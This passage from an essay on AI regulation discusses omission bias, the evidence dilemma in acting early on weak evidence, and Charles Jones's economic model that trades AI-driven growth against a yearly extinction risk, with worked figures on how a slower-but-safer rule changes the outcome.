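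Because of omission bias, the more plausible complaint about overlooked harms depends on the legal default, as it does for trucks and medicines. When companies may release any model they like, people are more likely to overlook disasters that regulation could have prevented, whereas under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act they are more likely to overlook delayed cures.

Both arguments also usually lack the numbers they need. Andreessen's claim requires an estimate of how long a particular rule would delay a particular treatment. A requirement to publish a safety framework might delay it by days, while a halt to frontier research might delay it by years. Tobacco and fossil fuels, like leaded petrol, are famous cases because the warnings about them proved right, so they can't show how often waiting for evidence is a mistake.

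The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden advance. Ziosi adds that a premature rule can entrench an ineffective policy.

This is the choice between acting and waiting from the discussion of option value, but here nobody knows how long the wait would last. Rules that produce information make the choice easier because they are cheap and a government can repeal them. A reporting rule that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if it has a 1 percent chance each year of leading to a decision that is $5 billion better. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a rule of this kind, under which companies describe their own precautions and government bodies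 check those descriptions.

However, its reports will mostly be about danger, since developers have to disclose serious incidents but not useful products they dropped or postponed because of the law. A regulator that wanted evidence on both kinds of mistake could ask companies to record those decisions too, with dates and reasons, though companies would have a motive to exaggerate them.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

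The economist Charles Jones put both sides into one calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI before stopping, after which the danger ends and people keep their gains. It maximizes

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT).

The first part is the chance of surviving T years, and u(c) is the value of a life with consumption c, which starts at 1. The best time to stop is when

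u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets its current value at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the right side is 10, so society should use AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

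How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The middle column below gives Jones's case, and the other columns apply his formula to different risks. The figures in brackets are the total chance of extinction that society would accept.

| | Yearly risk 0.1% | Yearly risk 1% | Yearly risk 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1** | 940 years (61%) | 40 years (33%) | Never start |
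| **γ = 2** | 27 years (2.6%) | 4.5 years (4.4%) | Never start |
| **γ = 3** | 14 years (1.4%) | 2.4 years (2.4%) | Never start |

People would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if γ = 1, but would stop when they were 57 percent richer if γ = 2. Economists often use values in this range, so people who agree about AI can use the model to justify very different policies. The yearly risk matters just as much, and a few years without a catastrophe are compatible with every column.

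Jones also considers the case where AI lengthens lives, which makes people willing to accept much more risk. If AI would double someone's remaining life, and they cared only about their own expected years of life, they would accept up to a 50 percent chance of dying at the start. People who value future generations would object, since extinction would also prevent later generations from being born.

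Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell reply in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth may shorten the dangerous period and reduce the total risk, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. The argument is strongest if the danger comes from remaining at a certain level of technology. If the danger comes mainly from each new advance, reaching the advances sooner leaves less time to prepare for them.

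A larger limitation of the simple model for judging regulation is that society can only use AI or stop, whereas most proposed rules would make AI somewhat slower and somewhat safer. Suppose that γ = 2 and that a rule cuts growth from 10 percent to 9 but halves the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5. Society would use AI for about 11 years instead of 4.5. This longer use would raise the total risk slightly, from 4.4 to 5.4 percent, but people would end up 2.7 times as rich as at the start instead of 1.6. In the model's units, expected welfare is 6 without AI, 6.08 with AI but no rule, and 6.27 with both, so the rule more than triples the gain from AI.

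If the rule instead cut the yearly risk only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, society would be worse off with the rule and 9 percent growth than with no rule. Applying the model to SB 1047 would require knowing how much the bill would have slowed growth and reduced the risk, and in 2024 neither its supporters nor its opponents had good estimates of either.
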